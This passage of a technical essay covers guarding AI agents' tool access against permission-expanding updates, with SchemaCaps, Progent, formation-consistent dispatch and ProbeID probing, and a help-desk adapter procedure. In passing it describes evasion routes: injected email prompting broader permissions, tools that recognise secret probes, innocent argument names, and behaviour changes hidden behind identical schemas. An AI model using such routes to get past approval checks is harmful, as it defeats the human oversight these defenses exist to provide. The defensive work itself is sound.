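Many of its questions were also unnecessary. Ameur and colleagues' counts imply that almost two thirds of the 617 questions were about updates that gave the agent no new authority visible in the schema. Such updates, like the shorter limit on a reply's text, matter to the agent's maintainers but don't need a security approval.

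### Asking only when authority grows

Administrators of cloud services have had a better test for years. An access policy in Amazon's cloud is a list of statements that allow or deny actions, and the effect of an edit can be hard to see. In *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, Backes, Bolignano and colleagues describe Zelkova, a tool from 2018 that translates two policies into logical formulas. A solver then determines whether one policy allows every request that the other allows.

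In an example from Backes and colleagues, a narrow policy lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and its answers. A broad policy lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. The solver can prove that replacing the broad policy with the narrow one adds no access. The reverse change would let anyone except students read the answers. Comparing policies is very hard in theory, but Backes and colleagues report that Zelkova resolves 99% of real queries in under 160 milliseconds. AWS offers a similar check, CheckNoNewAccess, which returns PASS if a new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't and FAIL otherwise.

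Browsers follow the same principle. They disable an extension when an update adds a permission, as Ameur and colleagues note. Their own system, SchemaCaps, applies it to the arguments of a tool. It accepts an update without asking if

π_K[*S*′] ⊆ π_K[*S*],

so that the authority-bearing arguments gain no new combination of effective values. They call such an update non-amplifying.

Combinations of arguments matter as well as their separate values. Suppose a tool requires either an `id` or a `full_path`, and an update removes that requirement. Either argument could already be omitted, so checking them one at a time would miss the change. But a call can now omit both, which leaves the server to choose the target.

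When a server publishes a new version of an approved tool, SchemaCaps goes through these checks in order:

1. Ask if the server's identity has changed.
2. Ask if somebody has relabelled an existing argument as harmless.
3. Ask if the tool has lost its read-only hint, or has gained a hint that it is destructive or reaches outside systems.
4. Accept if the schema is identical, so that only the description or title can have changed.
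5. Ask if the old schema has rules linking its arguments, or if either schema contains a reference that the program can't resolve.
6. For each argument that nobody has labelled harmless, ask if it can now have an effective value that the old schema ruled out, or if the program can't tell.
7. Otherwise accept, and record the new schema as the approved one.

When a changed tool needs new approval, the client suspends it by hiding it from the model and refusing calls to it. A person can then approve the new version, approve it with a tighter policy on its arguments, or reject it. If a later release stays within the schema the person originally approved, the client lifts the suspension.

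The rebuilt `reply` triggers no action until check 6, where `cc` fails and the client suspends the tool. The team could approve the update with a policy that accepts only calls without `cc`, which would leave the agent with the same abilities as before.

SchemaCaps treats every unlabelled argument as authority-bearing, because nobody can label a field such as `cc` before it exists. At worst, a missing label causes an unnecessary question.

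The alternative is to guess from an argument's name whether it carries authority. When Ameur and colleagues tried this, a quarter of the arguments their program flagged were harmless, and it found at most 60% of the arguments that did carry authority. In a staged attack, it missed a change to `env`, which selects the environment where a tool deploys software. Guessing would have cut the number of questions from 645 to 413, but it offers little protection because a malicious developer can evade it by giving an argument an innocent name.

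### What SchemaCaps proves and what it assumes

Ameur and colleagues used Coq, a proof checker, to prove that a series of non-amplifying updates is non-amplifying as a whole. A developer therefore can't add authority through many small updates that each pass. The 117-line proof assumes that the comparison at each step was correct.

The comparison hasn't been proved correct. No program can decide for every pair of JSON schemas whether one accepts everything that the other does. SchemaCaps uses an existing library that gave wrong answers on 4 of 17 trial inputs, all involving Boolean values. It works around that fault and searches for a counterexample before accepting any "yes" answer. On the real releases, Ameur and colleagues generated 55,003 calls from schemas that the rule had accepted, and the old schemas accepted every call.

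A separate benchmark of 600 artificial schema changes found mistakes in the version of SchemaCaps that the conference had reviewed. Each change was small enough for a program to work out the right answer by trying every possible value. Of the 600 changes, 330 gave an agent new authority, and SchemaCaps silently accepted 27 of those.

In 24 of the 27 cases, the update removed a field that had been required or had a default. Suppose `visible_to` is a required field whose only permitted value is `requester`, and an update deletes it. The effective value changes from `requester` to ⊥, so the server decides who sees the comment, even though the schema looks stricter with one field fewer. In the other three cases, an object had accepted extra fields only of a certain type, and the update declared a field that allowed values outside that type.

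Ameur and colleagues added a check for each mistake. The repaired rule missed none of the 330 changes, and none of 333 in a second set where the reviewed version had missed 33. The repairs didn't increase the number of questions about the real releases. But the program they had used to audit their results on those releases had the same flaw in handling deleted fields, so its clean results were weaker evidence than they had seemed. The benchmark also leaves out most large schemas because they have too many possible values to try.

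Even a perfect comparison would leave one assumption, that the server's effects never exceed what the authority-bearing arguments permit. This is close to premise 3 of the confinement argument, that the API behaves as the adapter's author assumed, and the @mention violates both.

### What each rule costs

| Rule | Questions about existing tools | Changes it accepts silently |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the whole definition | 2,004 | New behaviour behind an unchanged definition |
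| Pin the input schema | 1,197 | New behaviour behind an unchanged schema, and new descriptions |
| Ask if the new schema accepts any request that the old one rejected | 693 | As for schema pinning, plus some changes to defaults and removed fields, and new behaviour released with a narrower schema |
| SchemaCaps without labels | 645 | New behaviour behind an unchanged or narrower schema, and new descriptions |
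| Ask only if old calls may break | 617 | All 412 compatible changes that let an agent send something new |

Every rule would also ask about the 907 tools that were new in some release.

SchemaCaps produces only 28 more questions than the compatibility rule, but most of them are about different changes. By subtraction, the two rules overlap on only about 220. The 693-question rule is easier to explain and produces almost as few questions, but it missed 22 changes that SchemaCaps would have flagged. SchemaCaps classified seven of these as amplifying and couldn't classify the other 15. A team could use the simpler rule and check defaults and deleted fields separately.

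### Policies that change during a task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the same test on policies that change while an agent works. A language model writes a policy for each task, listing the tool calls the agent may make and conditions on their arguments. The model can propose a new policy whenever the agent learns something. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, Progent applies the new policy *P*′ automatically when *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*). Any other update needs approval, even one that removes ten permissions and adds one.

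For example, an agent has permission to post on Slack and then learns that the user's name there is `alice`. The model proposes restricting posts to that recipient, and Progent accepts the change immediately. If an injected email then causes the model to propose allowing it to send email, the solver detects that this expands the agent's permissions, and the change has to wait for approval.

On AgentDojo, Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of updates needed approval. The test imitated a careless user by approving every request, so the reduction came entirely from the policies. The initial policy alone cut the rate to 2.5%. This suggests that a good policy protects even users who always click "yes", but the test didn't measure how much a careful approver would add.

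Progent compares policies, so it can miss a change in the schema. For example, a policy might allow `reply` whenever the ticket is in the queue. After the update, the same policy would also allow a reply with any `cc`, because it has no condition on that field. Progent wouldn't detect this because the policy hasn't changed. The help desk would need to check the schema as well, or write policies that reject any argument they don't list.

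### Requests that are waiting during an update

A person sometimes approves a single request instead of a tool. Suppose a supervisor has to approve any reply that offers compensation, and the team replaces the adapter while one is waiting. Rejecting the reply wastes the supervisor's time, but sending it through the new adapter could change what the reply does.

In September, Kim and Kang proposed formation-consistent dispatch for this situation. When the model makes a request, the system records the version of the tool that was shown to the model. It can also record one successor, which may carry out the request only after the old version has retired and finished its outstanding work. If somebody approves another version later, that approval applies only to new requests.

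Before recording a successor, the system checks that, for this particular request,

actual effects ⊆ summarised effects ⊆ permitted effects.

For each tool, a reviewer writes a profile explaining how to derive a summary of the tool's effects from its source code. A program then checks that the summary stays within what the user approved, but the system trusts the profile to ensure that the summary covers the actual effects. These two conditions have the same structure as *E* ⊆ *Ê* ⊆ *B* in the soundness argument, and they likewise depend on someone having predicted the effects correctly.

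Kim and Kang wrote four profiles, for the Git, DBHub, GitHub and Azure servers, and tested them on 32 official releases. The profiles handled 29 without any release-specific change. The other three were DBHub releases in which developers had moved the relevant code, and the system escalated them for review. The tested releases were ones near known changes in behaviour, so 29 out of 32 isn't a success rate for ordinary updates.

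They then compared four rules on six requests to create a repository. The model made all six with version 1.4.0 of GitHub's server, but that version was retired before the requests ran, so version 1.3.0 ran them. Three requests set `private` explicitly, and the other three omitted it. When `private` is omitted, version 1.4.0 creates a private repository and version 1.3.0 creates a public one.

| Rule | Explicitly private requests completed | Requests without the field completed |
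|---|---|---|
| Pin the exact version | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Reject the whole release | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Approve the whole release | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3, all public |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

These were three repetitions of two requests, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't measure how often it would help. They also show that a release can be safe for one request and unsafe for another, a difference that a single decision about the whole release can't reflect.

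Because the profiles work from source code, they can also detect code changes that leave the schema the same, such as those in the Git server and in DBHub's read-only mode. An ETDI hash would not change in either case unless the developer issued a new definition. But each profile takes expert work and covers only one path through a tool's code. The GitHub profile stops at the outgoing request. A similar profile for the help desk would stop at the `POST` that creates the comment, so it would not cover the email the server then sends to Dana.

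### Testing behaviour behind an identical schema

A team without a tool's source code can compare the tool's responses with earlier ones. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends an approved tool up to 512 valid test inputs, called probes, and stores the responses. Before an agent uses the tool, the system repeats a secret random selection of the probes. It ignores fields that normally vary, such as timestamps, and refuses the tool if the new responses differ too much from the stored ones. Secrecy matters because a malicious tool that recognised the probes could answer only those correctly.

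To find out how often real tools change, Chen and colleagues repeated the same probes on 16 public MCP servers over eleven weeks. The responses of 7 of the 59 tools changed beyond their usual variation, although the servers' version numbers were pinned. Three were weather tools that returned new content. One recommended pages of AWS documentation, and by day 55 its answers no longer matched the original answers at all. The last three changed after the same versions were reinstalled, because a library they depended on had moved to a new major version that worded its error messages differently.

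None of these changes appeared malicious. They show that pinning a tool's version number doesn't keep its behaviour from changing. A hash that covers every library, as the ticket adapter's loader requires, would have caught the three changes after reinstallation, but not changes in remote content.

Chen and colleagues also gave an agent 16 tasks in which some tools had been replaced by versions that returned wrong values. Wrong values reached the agent in 15 tasks without probing and in 9 with probing. The benchmark scored every task as a success in both conditions, so a team checking only task success would have missed the problem.

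The remaining wrong values came from two tools whose probes never reached the change. One of them works on data created in earlier calls, and its probes requested data that didn't exist. Changes that affect few inputs are hard to catch for the same reason. In another test, a change to one input in twenty got past the original thresholds on 14 of 22 tools. Stricter thresholds, which the researchers set after seeing those results, caught far more but also refused every legitimate update in the tests that changed a tool's answers. Each such update needs a new set of stored responses, and someone has to approve the new behaviour before recording it.

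Probing also doesn't suit many actions. The team can't post hundreds of test comments on customers' tickets, so it would have to use a test account. More importantly, ProbeID compares only what a tool returns, and the ticket adapter returns "posted" whether or not the server also emails Dana.

### Approval fatigue

People who see too many approval requests stop reading them. Ameur and colleagues acknowledge that even 645 questions in 21 months "still invite rubber-stamping", and they haven't tested how users would respond. Bhatt and colleagues also list repeated approval as a challenge for their design.

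The proportion of approval requests that are important may matter as much as the total number. Full pinning would require approval for all the compatible changes known to add authority (at least 76), but they would make up about one request in 26. With SchemaCaps, they would make up about one in eight. The compatibility rule wouldn't require approval for any of them.

Grouping questions can reduce their number further. SchemaCaps would have asked 37 questions about the mobile-automation server's new file-path arguments, one for each tool. A client could instead ask once and list the tools. A team can also label arguments such as page size as harmless after first seeing them.

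The approval request should describe what the change newly allows the agent to do. "The agent will be able to email a copy of any reply to any address" is much harder to accept without thinking than "`reply` has changed. Approve?", which gives the reader little reason to refuse.

If the client suspends `reply` while customers are waiting, whoever is asked to approve the changed adapter is under pressure to say yes. A team that controls its own adapter can avoid this by keeping the approved version running while somebody reviews the new one. It can also avoid most approval requests by leaving new fields out of the adapter until a person asks for them.

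### A procedure for rebuilding the ticket adapter

The help desk's team could combine these rules as follows:

1. **Keep the approved adapter running.** Build the new one separately and give it access only to a test account.
2. **Generate only listed fields.** The agent may supply `ticket` and `text`, so `cc` stays out. The build job reports every new operation, field and default in the API's specification, for somebody to read later.
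3. **Compare the tool schemas.** Stop for a person if an argument without a "harmless" label can have a new effective value, or if the program can't tell.
4. **Compare the calls and responses.** Send the same requests to both adapters in a sandbox, including forbidden ones such as a reply on ticket 9020. Stop for a person if an outgoing call differs or the model would receive something different. This catches a missing queue check after a model has rewritten the code.
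5. **Compare the token's permissions.** Use the issuer's policy checker if it has one. Then try a test token with the same permissions on every operation in the new specification, including the ticket export. **The @mention change still passes at this point.**
6. **Test the live effects.** Rerun the live-effects check from the adapter's original checklist, and stop if it finds an unexpected change or email.
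7. **Approve the exact version.** If no step has stopped, the release can go ahead automatically with a new hash. Otherwise, the person responsible for the limit on `reply` decides, using a description of what the agent could newly do.
8. **Deal with waiting requests.** Finish them on the old adapter before retiring it, or ask for approval again.

Suppose the vendor starts processing mentions in plain-text comments, which `format = plain` used to prevent. The API's specification stays the same, so steps 2 and 3 detect no change. Both adapters send identical calls and return "posted", which satisfies step 4. The token still permits only reading and commenting. Step 6 is the first step that can detect the change, because a copy of the test reply arrives in another user's mailbox.

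But the team may never get to step 6, because it rebuilds the adapter when the specification changes, and here the specification hasn't changed. The live test therefore has to run on a schedule as well as after each rebuild. Even if it runs every night, Dana could receive up to a day's worth of other customers' replies before anyone finds out.
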